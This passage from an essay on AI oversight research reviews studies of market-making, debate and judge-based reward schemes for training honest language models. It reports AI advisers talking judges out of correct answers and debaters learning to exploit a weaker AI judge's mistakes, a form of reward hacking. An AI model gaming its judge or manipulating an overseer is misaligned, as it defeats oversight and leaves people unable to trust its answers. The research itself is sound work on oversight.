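As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested the marginal-value mechanism on a model. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer definitions, a theorem and examples, and their working software runs a market for buyers instead of training a model. The available experiments all test related mechanisms.

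Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both predictor and trader, for up to ten rounds. From their first answers to their final ones, the Qwen models improved by an average of about 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set, while the GPT models' average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

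These results provide little evidence about the rewards, because Gho and colleagues didn't train the models. They prompted the trader to shift the prediction but didn't reward it for succeeding. Some of the improvement may just come from answering the same question several times. Gho and colleagues also didn't test a dishonest trader, which is the case the scheme is meant to handle.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a more relevant measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They had a model argue for the right answer and then for a wrong one, and calculated how much more reward it would earn for the right one. They used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the speakers.

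| Scheme | Extra reward for arguing the right answer (maximum 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers without help | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument, as in RLHF | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a single adviser | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge heard one argument, the speaker had no more incentive to be honest than if it had been rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already thought. The incentive was much weaker when the judge questioned an adviser, apparently because the adviser could talk the judge out of correct answers. Debate did best, but its advantage was modest and the models are now old. The researchers assigned the answers that speakers argued for, so the study measured the incentive to be honest but didn't show that a model would learn from it.

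Other researchers have trained models through debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see in full, and they had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task properly. The paper recommends trying debate next on "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers no program can check and which most need a human judge.

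The judge remains the weak point. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Wells et al., 2026), training with a weaker AI judge made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper also reports that people correct their judgements through debate while weaker AI models don't. This is a particular concern for the marginal-value mechanism, because training takes far more judgements than people have time to make, so a developer would probably use an AI judge for most of them. If that judge kept a forecast of 0.4 after hearing about the bank, the partial claim would earn 0.311 again and the correction would earn nothing.

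A first test could use the benchmark's method without training a model. Researchers would instruct the first speaker either to disclose everything or to leave out a fact that changes the answer, then let other copies of the model respond. They would then check which opening statement earned more with judges of different ability. If omission still earned more with the best available judge, training a model on the rewards would have little point.
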